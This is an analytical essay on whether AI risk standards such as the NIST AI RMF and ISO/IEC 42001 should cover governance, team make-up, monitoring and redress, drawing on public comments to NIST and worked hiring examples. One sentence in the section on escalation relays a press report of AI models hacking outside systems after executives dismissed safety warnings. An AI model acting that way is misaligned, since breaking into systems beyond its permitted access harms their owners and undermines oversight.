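# Should AI risk management standards cover governance, team composition and redress?

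## What AI risk standards are and what the dispute is about

On 29 July 2021 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government agency for measurement and technical standards, published a request in the Federal Register (2021) for the public's help with a framework for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. Congress had directed NIST to write one for voluntary use. The request listed twelve topics for comment. The twelfth was "the extent to which the Framework should include governance issues", and NIST's examples were the "make up of design and development teams", "monitoring and evaluation", and "grievance and redress".

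The topic may have been added late, since the "and" that normally precedes the last item of a list comes before the eleventh. It also differs in kind from most of the notice. NIST had listed the characteristics of trustworthy AI as accuracy, explainability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security and the mitigation of harmful bias. An engineer can look for most of these in the system itself, but a complaints procedure is part of the organization that uses the system. Two employers can run the same software, with identical test results, and differ completely in who answers for its mistakes and what a rejected applicant can do about them.

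NIST used "governance" as an umbrella term for all of this. In its narrower sense, governance means setting out who in an organisation is responsible for AI decisions, who has authority over them and who reviews them. A better umbrella term is "organisational requirements", meaning provisions about people and procedures rather than about measured properties of a system.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (the AI RMF) in January 2023, after 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework covers every example from 2021, so on paper it answers NIST's question. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers most of the same topics. Whether such provisions belong in these documents is still disputed, and NIST is revising its framework on White House instructions, according to a notice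 at the top of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Much of the disagreement is about how much force a provision carries and whom it protects, which a table of contents does not show.

### Frameworks, standards and laws

A risk management standard gives organisations a shared vocabulary and list of tasks, so that a developer, a buyer and an auditor can mean roughly the same thing by "we assessed the risks". How much it requires of anyone depends on the type of document.

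An organisation can adopt all, part or none of a voluntary framework, and nobody checks whether it complies. No law requires a company to adopt a certifiable standard either, but the requirements are definite enough for an outside auditor to check whether the company meets them. A company that does gets a certificate, and one that doesn't may lose customers who insist on it. A law applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach.

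These categories overlap. An optional text gains legal consequences when a large customer writes a voluntary framework into its contracts or a legislature refers to a standard in a statute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management initiatives for general-purpose AI remain voluntary, while a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements.

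Much of the difference depends on auxiliary verbs. In the drafting rules of ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a provision on automated hiring decisions reads "employers shall offer an appeal", an employer that offers none cannot claim to conform. If the verb is "should", the employer can take another approach and keep its certificate. "May" would only permit the employer to offer an appeal, which it could probably do already.

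Even "shall" in a standard binds only organisations that want to claim conformity, whereas in a statute it creates a duty for everyone the statute covers. "May" in a statute often gives a regulator the power to act.

### The NIST AI RMF

The central part of NIST's framework, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), is a set of outcomes, which are short descriptions of what is true of an organisation that manages its AI risks well. One outcome is that executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems. This form follows from the 2021 plan, in which NIST promised a "non-prescriptive" catalogue of outcomes that would fit under any country's laws.

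The outcomes fall under four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities, training and the culture around risk, and NIST intends it to apply across the other three. Map covers the context of a particular system, meaning its purpose, its users and the people it could affect, and should give the organisation enough information to decide whether to build or buy the system at all. Measure covers testing before and after release. Manage covers ranking the risks found, deciding what to do about each, and preparing for incidents. NIST divides the four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Govern has 19 of the subcategories, more than a quarter, and they concern the organisation and its dealings with outsiders far more than the behaviour of any one system. The other functions contain further organisational requirements.

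They are also optional, like the rest of the AI RMF. NIST warns that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets organisations select among the categories and subcategories, though it expects most users to put the Govern outcomes in place first. The suggested actions in the companion Playbook are optional too. A company could truthfully claim to use the AI RMF whether it had adopted only the testing outcomes or all 72, so a customer would have to ask which ones it had adopted. There is also no settled way to tell whether adopting all 72 makes a company safer. NIST's roadmap for the framework lists measuring its effectiveness as future work.

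### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, like the ISO standards for quality and information security. It sets requirements for an organisation's policies and procedures "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications", according to Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*. Unlike a technical standard, it consists almost entirely of organisational requirements, and it addresses the properties of a given system only through the procedures for specifying and testing it.

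The full text is in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), a national edition identical to the international one. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They are worded with "shall", and an organisation cannot choose which of them to follow. Top management must establish an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess its AI risks, carry out impact assessments, make sure that staff are competent, run internal audits and correct failures to meet the requirements.

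Annex A then lists 38 controls, which are measures that change a risk, such as a process for reporting concerns or a plan for telling users about incidents. The controls also contain the word "shall", which is confusing because, according to the start of the annex, organisations do not have to use all of them. The "shall" applies only once an organisation has chosen the control.

To choose its controls, the organisation assesses its risks against criteria it has set itself, decides how to treat them, and works out which controls the treatment needs. It compares its list with Annex A to check that it has not forgotten anything necessary. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. It may leave out a control if, for example, the risk assessment did not show a need for it. Finally, the designated managers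 approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

This is stricter than the NIST arrangement, where an organisation can skip an outcome without explaining why. An auditor can read the statement of applicability and challenge a weak justification for excluding a control. But the organisation bases that justification on its own risk assessment, so its controls can only cover what it considers a risk. Outsiders may also not see the reasoning. SAP, the German software company, publishes its statement, but the standard requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

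Annex B adds guidance on each control, mostly worded with "should" and "can". Organisations that ignore this guidance do not have to justify that in their statement of applicability.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to other people

In these documents, "risk" can mean the chance that something goes wrong for the organisation, such as a lawsuit, a bad hire or a stolen model, or it can mean the chance that the organisation's system harms somebody else. This difference matters more to what the standards should cover than any single provision does.

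An imaginary employer has 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. It buys a tool that scores the applications and passes the top 500 to human interviewers. The tool is faulty because it marks people down for gaps in their employment, whether or not the gaps are relevant to the job. As a result, 300 people who would otherwise have made the shortlist miss it, and 300 equally able people take their places.

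The employer is barely affected, because its shortlist is as good as it would have been and every job gets filled. Suppose it puts the chance of a successful legal claim at 2 per cent and the cost at $1 million, which makes the expected loss $20,000. If a staffed appeals process costs $150,000 a year, an employer that counts only its own losses will not build one. It will still care about the quality of the people it hires, the security of their data and its compliance with employment law.

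The 300 have already lost the interview, which is a certain harm to them rather than a 2 per cent chance of one. If other employers use the same tool, they may keep losing interviews for the same reason. Once their loss counts as a risk, it matters who the rejected people are, what they have in common, whether they can find out why they failed, and whether anyone will reconsider them. The employer's ordinary records hold little of this information, because people it never hired don't get the chance to prove the score wrong.

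ISO/IEC 42001 contains both meanings. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", and the risk assessment identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's. This is the employer's point of view. But the assessment must also cover consequences for individuals and societies. A separate clause requires an impact assessment that deals only with them, and the guidance recommends considering effects on people's "life opportunities", which surely include jobs. The organisation must then "consider" the results in its risk assessment. An employer that follows the standard honestly therefore has to include the 300 in its paperwork, but it can still record the harm, judge it acceptable by its own criteria, and carry on.

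NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk more widely but reaches a similar position. It combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, which can fall on individuals, communities, organisations, society or the planet. It also notes that the people a system harms "are not always direct users". In hiring, for example, the user is the recruiter, but job applicants can be harmed. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation, or of another party involved in the system's life cycle, to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. This definition suits a company risking its own money better than it suits hiring, where the employer decides how much risk to tolerate and the applicants bear most of it.

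The two meanings do converge when employers have to pay heavily for harm to others. If the 300 could sue easily, or a regulator fined employers for such faults, the $20,000 would grow until an appeals process was cheap by comparison. How far a voluntary standard needs to protect outsiders therefore depends partly on how well the law already protects them.

### One tool, five requirements

The hiring tool can also show what the different kinds of requirement look like in practice.

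| Kind | What the employer does | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Tests whether scores predict performance in the job, and whether they differ by sex, age or ethnicity | Measure 2.5 (validity and reliability), Measure 2.11 (fairness and bias) | Control A.6.2.4 (verification and validation) |
| Governance | Names an executive who approves the tool and can withdraw it | Govern 2.1 (roles), Govern 2.3 (executive responsibility) | Clause 5.3 and control A.3.2 (roles and responsibilities) |
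| Team | Brings recruiters, an employment lawyer and people with interrupted careers into the design work | Govern 3.1 (diverse team), Map 1.2 (range of disciplines and backgrounds) | Control A.4.6 (human resources) |
| Monitoring | Reviews rejections every month for new errors and disparities | Measure 2.4 (behaviour in use), Manage 4.1 (monitoring plans) | Control A.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring) |
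| Redress | Lets a rejected applicant ask a person to review the decision and change it | Measure 3.3 (reporting problems and appealing outcomes) | Control A.8.3 (external reporting) |

An outside tester with a copy of the tool and suitable data could check the technical requirement without meeting the employer. Checking the other requirements means examining the employer's records and staff, and what it did the last time something went wrong.

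The labels match, but the content differs greatly. ISO/IEC 42001 is firm on governance, because no organisation can exclude clause 5.3. On teams it is much weaker than the NIST outcome. Control A.4.6 requires an organisation that adopts it to document the people it uses and their competences, and an all-engineer team could satisfy that with an accurate list of engineers. Diversity appears only in the guidance, under which the organisation should consider the need for "diverse expertise" and can include particular demographic groups. Under the monitoring control, the organisation "shall" define what the system's ongoing operation needs, but this only "should" include, at a minimum, monitoring its performance.

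The gap is widest on redress. NIST's outcome includes a way for affected people to appeal against a system's decisions. When NIST matched its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the nearest equivalents it found for that outcome were the guidance on information for users, external reporting and communicating incidents, none of which provides an appeal. Control A.8.3 requires an employer to give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts, and the guidance mentions unfairness as an example. A rejected applicant could use that channel to report what the tool got wrong, but the employer could log the report and leave the rejection in place without breaching the control. NIST's framework, which includes the appeal, is voluntary. An auditor can check the ISO control, but it requires only a reporting channel, and an employer can exclude it if it gives its reasons.

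## The arguments for and against a wider scope

NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* lists 106 responses to the July 2021 request for information (RFI). The number of respondents is slightly lower, because a trade association for app developers appears twice and NIST removed Queer in AI's comment at the group's request. Companies, trade associations, consultancies and universities sent most of the responses. Only a few came from groups that work mainly on civil rights or privacy, such as Color Of Change, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project.

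### Answers to the twelfth topic

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for large technology companies, opposed a wider scope most clearly. ITI (2021) called design teams, monitoring and redress important, but asked NIST to "avoid attempting to address governance issues" in the first version of its framework. The framework already had to cover a wide variety of risks and ways of reducing them, and ITI thought more topics might complicate it needlessly. NIST had published roadmaps for future work alongside its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, and ITI suggested another that would prioritize those three subjects.

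This objection is mostly about timing. Elsewhere in its letter, ITI argued for patience on the grounds that NIST could refer to standards with decades of practical experience behind them when it wrote its Cybersecurity Framework, while AI had no comparable standards.

IBM (2021) disagreed, writing that without good governance even a robust framework could suffer over time from unnoticed weaknesses. But it wanted NIST to narrow the word "governance" to the way organisations test, monitor and defend their measures for fairness, transparency and accountability. Of NIST's three examples, only monitoring clearly fits that definition. The make-up of the design team doesn't, and redress fits only if "defend" includes answering a complaint, which seems a stretch.

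The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), the country's largest business lobby, did not address the topic directly but gave relevant views under other headings. It opposed a "one-size-fits-all" framework and asked NIST not to duplicate the rules of heavily regulated sectors such as finance. Yet in its comments on workforce, it recommended that organisations settle who owns an AI project from the start, use multidisciplinary teams and formalise their processes. The Chamber noted that some people worry formal governance stifles innovation, but said "research has shown the opposite", without citing any. A company that followed the Chamber's recommendations would achieve a fair number of the outcomes in NIST's eventual Govern function.

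Dzombak, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) at Carnegie Mellon University supported a wider scope in *Comments on NIST AI RMF RFI*, quoting the systems theorist Donella Meadows: "Pay attention to what is important, not just what is quantifiable." They thought that the people who build and evaluate a system could reduce its risks by challenging assumptions, but that these people were also a likely weak point.

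Color Of Change, a US racial justice organisation, wanted much more than a voluntary framework could deliver. *Comments of Color Of Change* (Rejouis, 2021) called for regular independent audits and for regulators who could order redress, including suspending a discriminatory algorithm and deleting the data used to train it. EPIC (2021) asked NIST to give priority to protecting the people AI systems affect and to accountability for developing and using those systems.

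The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, took no position. Its submission, *Recent GAO AI Accountability Framework* (Mayo, 2021), was a short e-mail referring NIST to a framework GAO had just published for federal programme managers and outside auditors.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), two prominent civil liberties groups, are not on the list. Both wrote to NIST in September 2021, but about a separate proposal on bias in AI. CDT (2021) objected that the proposal did not mention built-in means of redress for cases where bias occurs. The ACLU wanted NIST to name affected communities as key stakeholders at every stage, and to seek to improve institutions before pushing them to add AI.

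### Trustworthiness or risk management?

ITI also asked what kind of document NIST was writing, since some topics in the request seemed to belong in a "trustworthiness framework". ITI considered this distinct from a risk management framework, though the two overlapped somewhat. It said that the characteristics of a trustworthy system were only one part of risk management and that NIST should not treat them as the whole.

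ITI worried that a focus on trustworthiness could push out security and privacy. This was a weak example, because NIST's list of trustworthy characteristics included both. But ITI was right to distinguish trustworthiness from risk management. Trustworthiness in NIST's sense is a set of qualities that a system has, while risk management is the work of looking for risks, ranking them and deciding how to respond. The distinction matters for scope because that work requires people with the time and authority to do it.

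This makes ITI's distinction hard to reconcile with its answer on governance. If NIST was to write a risk management framework, as ITI wanted, it could hardly avoid addressing who manages the risks. ITI's own reading list for NIST included the management system standard that later became ISO/IEC 42001. It also included Singapore's AI governance framework, which ITI described as focusing mainly on internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations and relations with stakeholders. ITI could consistently argue that NIST should address governance later, but it is harder to see how it could treat governance as a different subject.

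### What changed with the 2022 drafts

NIST included a governance function in the first draft of its AI Risk Management Framework, in March 2022. BSA | The Software Alliance, whose members include IBM, Microsoft and SAP, did not ask NIST to remove it. BSA sent a chart comparing the draft with its own framework on bias, which already called for executives to approve governance policies and make "go/no-go" decisions on high-risk systems.

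In its letter of April 2022, BSA objected to how the draft would work in practice, because much of it assumed that an organisation had full knowledge of a system and controlled it from start to finish. A company that buys a finished product has neither, and a company that sells a general-purpose tool may not know what its customers do with it. BSA also feared that the draft's emphasis on the characteristics of systems would encourage organisations to assess them "in isolation from their impact on people", a concern similar to one civil society groups had been raising.

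ITI also changed its position. In 2021 it had wanted to leave monitoring for later, but in its comments on the second draft it asked NIST to say more about the stages after deployment, including retirement, and pointed out that it had made the same request about the two previous documents. By February 2024 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) was praising the finished framework, which has 19 governance outcomes, on behalf of the business community.

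By the time it commented on the second draft, the ACLU was asking for more than the inclusion of governance. It wanted NIST to do more to put affected communities at the centre and examine the structures around AI systems, and to give guidance on when to shut a system down or choose an alternative without AI. *Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Starts With Institutional Reform*, an essay by two ACLU fellows (Grant and Xu, 2021), summarised these requests in an October 2022 update.

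The framework was always going to be voluntary, so these trade associations gave up very little by accepting governance provisions they were free to ignore. They might have reacted quite differently if the same provisions had been mandatory, so their acceptance does not show that industry conceded the argument.

### Harm depends on how people use the system

Supporters of a wider scope argue that harm comes from a system in use, so a standard that covers only the system itself will leave out much of that harm. In an example from ITI, the same type of neural network can steer a drone away from obstacles or help keep certain groups of people under surveillance. The two uses carry very different risks.

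The point holds even when two organisations use a system for the same purpose. Suppose a program for detecting cheating in exams wrongly flags 1 in 100 honest students. Two universities, each with 20,000 honest students, buy it and get about 200 false flags each. At the first university a lecturer rereads each flagged paper, while at the second a flag means an automatic fail. No test of the program can reveal this difference, because the program behaves identically at both.

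A defender of technical standards can reply that tests should account for context. A tester who knows who the students are and what follows a flag will be able to predict the 200 unjust fails at the second university. This reply is good but incomplete, and the Map function of NIST's framework already covers much of this information. But the obvious remedy at the second university is a rule about what staff do with a flag. Better software would reduce false accusations, but it would not give students who are still falsely accused a way to contest them.

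The argument shows that a standard has to cover how AI is used, but it leaves open whether the standard should prescribe a committee, an appeal process or any other particular measure. To estimate how much the wider scope matters, researchers could take a large sample of documented failures and judge whether better software alone would have prevented each harm, with everyone's conduct unchanged. If it usually would have, a technical standard could address most of these failures.

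### Some decisions come before any test

People also make decisions about a system before there is anything to test. The ACLU called the choices behind an algorithm "essentially policy decisions" and gave the example of bail. Whoever designs a tool to predict which defendants will fail to return to court must choose the variables and draw the line between high and low risk. In doing so, the designer acts as a member of the legal system.

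A tester can measure a risk tool's results at each cutoff and still not know which cutoff is right. In a made-up example, a court detains everyone who scores above the cutoff. With a high cutoff, the tool marks 100 of 1,000 defendants as high risk, 40 of whom would have missed their court date. With a lower cutoff, it marks 300, 70 of whom would have missed it. The lower cutoff prevents 30 more missed dates and jails 170 more people who would have turned up.

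A good test can detect the effects of many such decisions. Rejouis described Jordan Crowley, a kidney patient with one Black and three white grandparents. US patients became eligible for a transplant when their estimated kidney function fell below 20, and the formula for the estimate took race into account. Crowley's estimate was 17 if doctors treated him as white and 21 if they treated him as Black. They treated him as Black, so he did not qualify. A test of whether the software applied the formula correctly would have passed both estimates. But a test that compared estimates with direct measurements in Black patients could have exposed a faulty formula, without anyone inspecting the committee that adopted it.

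Measuring an AI system cannot reveal some other decisions, such as an organisation's failure to consider doing without AI. The choice of a test's pass mark is another example.

It follows that somebody must decide, and perhaps that the organisation should record who did and why. A provision about who takes part needs more support. Dzombak and colleagues thought that a team of engineers would approach a problem in the same way however varied their backgrounds, which is plausible, but they gave no evidence. Experiments on diverse teams are the obvious source of evidence.

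### What only the affected people can see

Testers can check only the cases they think of, and Dzombak and colleagues added that AI systems change after release, so the system in use may no longer be the one that passed. Rejouis cited a *Wall Street Journal* story about two women, Sonam Oberai and Verina LeGrand, who left work to care for their children. When they tried to return, hiring software did not advance their applications, although they had the qualifications and experience. Their real cases resemble those of the 300 people with employment gaps whom the imaginary employer's tool rejected. The applicants had information that was missing from the employer's records.

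CDT proposed redress. Rejouis drew almost the opposite conclusion from similar cases, arguing that evaluation has to come before deployment and that regulators should not rely on consumers to report harm. Rejouis reasoned that the average person is unlikely to know that a company used AI, let alone that the result was biased, and often finds out too late.

The arithmetic supports Rejouis, at least on detection. The imaginary employer's tool rejected 9,500 applicants, 300 of them because of the fault. If one in ten rejected applicants learns that software scored them, and one in ten of those complains, the employer gets about 95 complaints, 3 of them from people rejected because of the fault. Someone would have to read all the complaints closely to notice a pattern. Telling every applicant about the software would help, because the same complaint rate would then produce 30 relevant complaints,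 though they would be among 950.

Complaints can reveal faults in a system, and they can also get a wrong decision changed for the person who complained. Even if they are a poor way to find faults, they can still correct individual decisions, which no test before release can do.

Evidence on how known failures were first discovered would settle some of this disagreement. Two of Rejouis's examples were found without a complaints channel. Amazon itself found that its recruiting tool recommended only men, while outside journalists at *The Markup* uncovered racial disparities in mortgage approvals. But famous cases are a biased sample, because problems that an organisation fixes after a complaint are rarely written about.

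### Can anyone check?

The most practical objection to a wider scope is that organisational provisions are hard to verify. An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's error rate by running it on test data, but would find it much harder to tell whether the executive responsible for the tool would really withdraw it. If customers trust a certificate based on provisions that can't be checked, they may be worse off than with no certificate.

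Dzombak and colleagues suggested that an organisation could show accountability by documenting a governance structure that assigns it by role. For qualities that have no natural numerical measure, they proposed criteria like those of a "maturity model", a scale that runs from improvised to well-established practice. An auditor can check whether the governance document exists. But organisations can adopt a procedure on paper while daily practice stays the same, which researchers call decoupling, and an audit of documents is poorly suited to detecting it.

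The objection also applies more to some of NIST's examples than to others. Redress may be the easiest to check, since an auditor can count the appeals, see how long they took and how many changed the decision, or send in a test complaint. Team composition is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Executive responsibility is probably the hardest to check, because it is mainly visible when something goes wrong.

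The objection that some concepts are too immature for requirements would also exclude a good part of the technical content. The Chamber listed "explainability" and "robust accuracy", as well as "auditability", among the concepts it considered too immature. ITI told NIST that there was no real consensus on what fairness looks like in AI.

Commenters also disagreed about who should conduct audits. BSA asked NIST to make clear that "auditors" could be a company's own staff. Rejouis distrusted even outside auditors if the company hires them and reports their results, and wanted federal auditors instead. The ACLU asked for standards on publishing audits, which would let outsiders judge for themselves.

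A useful experiment would be to have two auditors separately assess the same organisations and compare their verdicts. If they often disagreed, the objection would be right. Even if they agreed, researchers would need to check whether the organisations with good marks went on to have fewer failures, because auditors can be very consistent in judging paperwork. Studies of firms certified under older management system standards bear on this second question.

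### The burden on small firms

The appeals process in the earlier example cost $150,000 a year, or $15 per applicant for an employer with 10,000 applicants. The same process would cost an employer with 200 applicants $750 per applicant, so it would not be sensible for a small firm to adopt it.

A small firm would not need that process, though. If ten of its 200 applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, a manager could do the work in a day. Much of the burden of organisational requirements comes from written policies, training records and internal audits rather than from the work those requirements are meant to ensure. A standard that lets small firms skip these formalities keeps most of the benefit, but makes the auditor's job harder.

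Technical requirements can be harder for small firms to meet than a requirement to handle appeals. Suppose a small employer's hiring tool shortlists 5 per cent of 200 applicants, 20 of whom have employment gaps. A fair tool would shortlist one of those 20 on average, but about 36 per cent of the time it would shortlist none, so shortlisting none is very weak evidence of bias. The employer has too few applicants to test for bias, but it can still read an appeal. The tool's developer can test for bias because it has data from many customers, but it is poorly placed to judge an individual appeal. This supports BSA's view that the two should share responsibility.

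People on both sides of the wider dispute wanted the effort put into managing a system's risks to depend on how much was at stake. BSA thought it impossible for any organisation to assess every AI feature it uses, since these now include spam filters and font recognition. It suggested starting with systems that the organisation cannot operate without, that affect people's legal position or important opportunities, or that could cause serious injury or threaten human rights. The Chamber also wanted a "risk triage". Rejouis asked for guidance for smaller companies and start-ups, to keep the barrier to entry low.

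However, a small firm's product can have high stakes. A start-up with five employees can sell a tool that screens a million people, and exempting it because it is small would protect the firm rather than those people. The main weakness of the cost argument is the lack of data on how much firms of different sizes spend on each provision, and on whether small firms do the work, buy a template, or lose customers who insist on the standard.

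### Attention and what it goes to

ITI's worry about complicating the framework is partly fair, because risk teams have limited time. A team that has 1,000 hours a year and spends 400 on policies and training records has 600 left to find out whether the system works. Policies are also easier to finish than difficult experiments, so teams may spend too much time on them.

But this assumes that the measurable risks are the ones that matter most. ITI and the Chamber both told NIST that nobody could effectively measure all AI risks, and asked for guidance on reasonable steps to take with those that can't be measured. The Chamber recommended "reasonable design, oversight, and monitoring" for reducing risk in general, and at least oversight and monitoring need people and procedures. A framework limited to measurable risks would have offered little help with a problem that both associations raised.

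A focus on testing can also take attention away from redress. A team that has to report an accuracy figure every month will work on improving it, and may leave letters from rejected applicants unanswered. Some of the time spent on governance also benefits testing, because test results matter more when somebody has the power to hold back a release.

This dispute is easier to measure than most. Researchers would need to find out what organisations stopped doing when they adopted governance provisions, for example whether they ran fewer tests or found fewer faults before release. If the missed faults then appeared in use, that would support ITI's position.

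### Who gave them the authority?

One argument against a wider scope is that standards bodies are good at agreeing on how to measure things, but nobody elected them to decide what an employer owes a rejected applicant. A provision on redress has to settle who may complain, who reviews the complaint and what a successful complainant gets, and legislatures and courts normally decide such questions. The list of respondents gives this objection some force. If only a handful of the 106 submissions come from groups that represent the people AI systems are used to assess, any consensus will be mostly among other groups.

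Both sides make versions of the argument. The Chamber wanted NIST to concentrate for now on concrete harms such as unlawful discrimination, which the law already defines. Rejouis thought the federal government had to develop accountability standards because the technology industry had shown it would not advance racial justice, and wanted civil rights experts to help write them. ITI's position depended on the alternative, and it apparently considered governance a suitable subject for standards when a regulator might otherwise write the rules. The EU's draft AI law would have let the European Commission write its own specifications where it found existing standards insufficient to protect fundamental rights. ITI urged the EU to rely instead on voluntary, industry-driven standards, and it included the governance of AI among their subjects.

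A standard that left out redress would still not be neutral, because a fairness test needs a definition of fairness, and whoever picks the definition decides which people bear more of the errors. If the lack of a mandate rules out redress, it should also rule out bias testing, but neither ITI nor the Chamber proposed excluding bias testing.

A better approach is for standards to cover how complaints are handled and leave compensation to the law. A standard can require an organisation to accept complaints, have them reviewed by someone who did not make the decision, and reply within a month, without specifying which complaints should succeed. The ACM US Technology Policy Committee, which speaks for a large professional society of computer scientists, asked NIST for something similar, with processes through which affected people could make enquiries and get redress "as appropriate". It wanted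 stricter standards where lives were at risk and in regulated areas, and expected market forces to be inadequate in many cases.

Even a bare procedure favours some people over others, so the objection still applies. Evidence can show whether affected people took part in writing a standard and whether their proposals changed the text, but it is a political judgement how much participation is enough to give the standard authority.

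### One structure for every organisation

IBM told NIST that roles vary across the industry. Either the corporate customer or the developer may set a system's purpose. One company may build the whole system, or an integrator may combine tools from several vendors. If the customer retrains the system on its own data, responsibility for testing may shift to the customer. IBM warned against artificial categories such as "users" and preferred to describe functions, such as providing the training data or defining the use.

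A requirement for a central AI committee under a senior executive, for example, would suit IBM, which has an AI Ethics Board, but would make no sense in a firm of five people. This is a strong argument against prescribing structures but a weaker one against prescribing outcomes, since a founder can meet a requirement such as "someone with authority can withdraw the system" as easily as a committee can.

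Responsibility is harder to assign when several organizations develop and use a system. BSA wanted NIST to acknowledge that developers and deployers share responsibility, but not to draw strict lines between their duties. Rejouis wanted overlapping duties, fearing that arguments over liability would distract from preventing harm. In the hiring example in the Color Of Change submission, the developer designs the tool to reject racial proxies and tests it for bias, and the vendor independently tests it again. The employer compares the people it interviews with the people who applied, reports problems to the developer and vendor, and offers remedies to applicants who suffered discrimination. Overlapping duties add the cost of duplicate tests, but when duties are divided, a gap between two contracts can leave nobody testing. Comparing failure rates under the two arrangements would show which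 danger is greater.

Flexible wording brings back the objection about verification, because a provision that fits more kinds of organisation is harder to audit. A standard can address this by requiring each organisation to write down its own specific arrangements and be audited against them, which is roughly how ISO/IEC 42001 works. An organisation can then pass by writing undemanding arrangements, unless the standard also sets a minimum for everyone, such as a named person who can switch the system off.

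## Governance: who is responsible and who can say no

A person with formal authority to withdraw an AI system also needs to hear about problems, know how much risk the organisation has agreed to accept, and be able to enforce the decision when a colleague objects because of a planned launch. Governance provisions cover these conditions roughly in that order, then add several layers of review to check whether they are met.

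Most of the matching NIST provisions are in Govern 1, on policies, and Govern 2, on accountability. Organisations can exclude the controls in the ISO/IEC 42001 column (numbers beginning with "A") but not the clauses.

| Step | Record it leaves | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and risk tolerance | Approved policy, risk scale, a score for each system | Govern 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | Clauses 5.2, 6.1.2; control A.2.2 |
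| Named owners | Inventory of systems with names and duties | Govern 1.6, 2.1, 2.3 | Clause 5.3; control A.3.2 |
| Escalation | Dated log of concerns and answers | Govern 2.1, 2.2 | Control A.3.3 |
| Authority to stop a release | Signed decisions, including refusals | Manage 1.1, 2.4 | Control A.6.2.5 |
| Internal audit | Findings and corrections | Govern 1.5 | Clauses 9.2, 10.2 |
| Board or top-level review | Papers and minutes | Govern 2.3 | Clause 9.3 |
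| Outside audit | Report or certificate, with its scope | Measure 1.3 (outside assessors optional) | Needed for certification only |

### Policy, owners and escalation

To write a policy, an organisation needs to know which laws apply to it, what it wants from AI and how much risk it will tolerate. NIST's Playbook describes the typical way to turn tolerance into a number, which is to rate the impact and likelihood of a possible harm, multiply the two ratings, and place the result on a scale such as red, amber and green.

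The imaginary employer with the faulty hiring tool could rate impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. If it counts only its own losses, it might give the fault 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood, for a score of 2, which is green. If it counts the 300 people who wrongly missed the shortlist, it might give 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood, for a score of 15, which would probably be red. So the policy has to specify whose losses count, or the person filling in the form will decide. Multiplication also gives a near-certain nuisance (1 × 5) the same score as an unlikely catastrophe (5 × 1), which is a good reason to have a separate rule for the worst harms.

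An auditor can recalculate the scores for a few systems from the evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment process that gives consistent and comparable results, so the auditor could also ask two teams to score the same tool independently. The auditor can also check dates, because managers who set the tolerance a week after seeing the test results probably set it to fit them.

The next input is a complete list of systems, since nobody can own a system the organisation doesn't know it has. NIST describes an inventory that holds each system's documentation, incident plans and contact names. An auditor can compare it with software invoices and may find a tool that the recruitment department bought without telling anyone. The auditor can then call the named owner of a listed system and ask what it is for and where it fails. One of the Playbook's questions is whether the person ultimately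 responsible knows the system's intended uses and limitations.

ISO/IEC 42001 is less specific about responsibility than its firm wording suggests. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority, but the only two it names are ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and reporting on how that system performs, neither of which is responsibility for a hiring tool. Control A.3.2 does cover AI roles, but it requires the organisation to define and allocate them "according to the needs of the organization", so the organisation decides how far down its hierarchy to assign responsibility.

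Escalation starts when someone raises a concern, such as a tester who notices that the tool marks people down for career gaps. NIST suggests that organisations define escalation routes for such concerns and adopt whistleblower policies. Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns. The ISO guidance on it is quite good, recommending confidential or anonymous reporting, investigators with suitable powers, timely escalation to management and protection from reprisals. But the guidance is not mandatory, so an organisation can conform to the control with just a shared mailbox.

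The record lists who raised each concern, who received it and what they decided. Working backwards from a fault that became public, or that engineers quietly fixed, is a better check than reading the record from start to finish, because the record contains only the concerns somebody logged. The aim is to find out whether anyone noticed the fault earlier, whom they told and where the message stopped.

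Safety warnings sometimes do reach senior management. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, a better reporting channel would have made little difference, because the warnings had already reached people with power, who were free to carry on.

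### Authority to stop a release

Whoever decides on a release should have the test results, the unresolved concerns and the risk tolerance in front of them, and should sign a record of the decision, the reasons and any conditions. The signed record matters because the incentives favour approval. A refusal immediately loses the organisation money or prestige, and everyone knows who refused. The harm from a bad approval is uncertain, comes later and often falls on strangers.

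The reporting line therefore matters. NIST suggests separating the management of development from the management of testing. It notes that testers in some organisations report through a risk function or directly to executives, which may help to counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon work already paid for. It also describes "effective challenge", an idea from bank supervision, in which the experts who question a decision have the authority and standing to change it. A tester whose bonus depends on the product manager is poorly placed to challenge decisions in this way.

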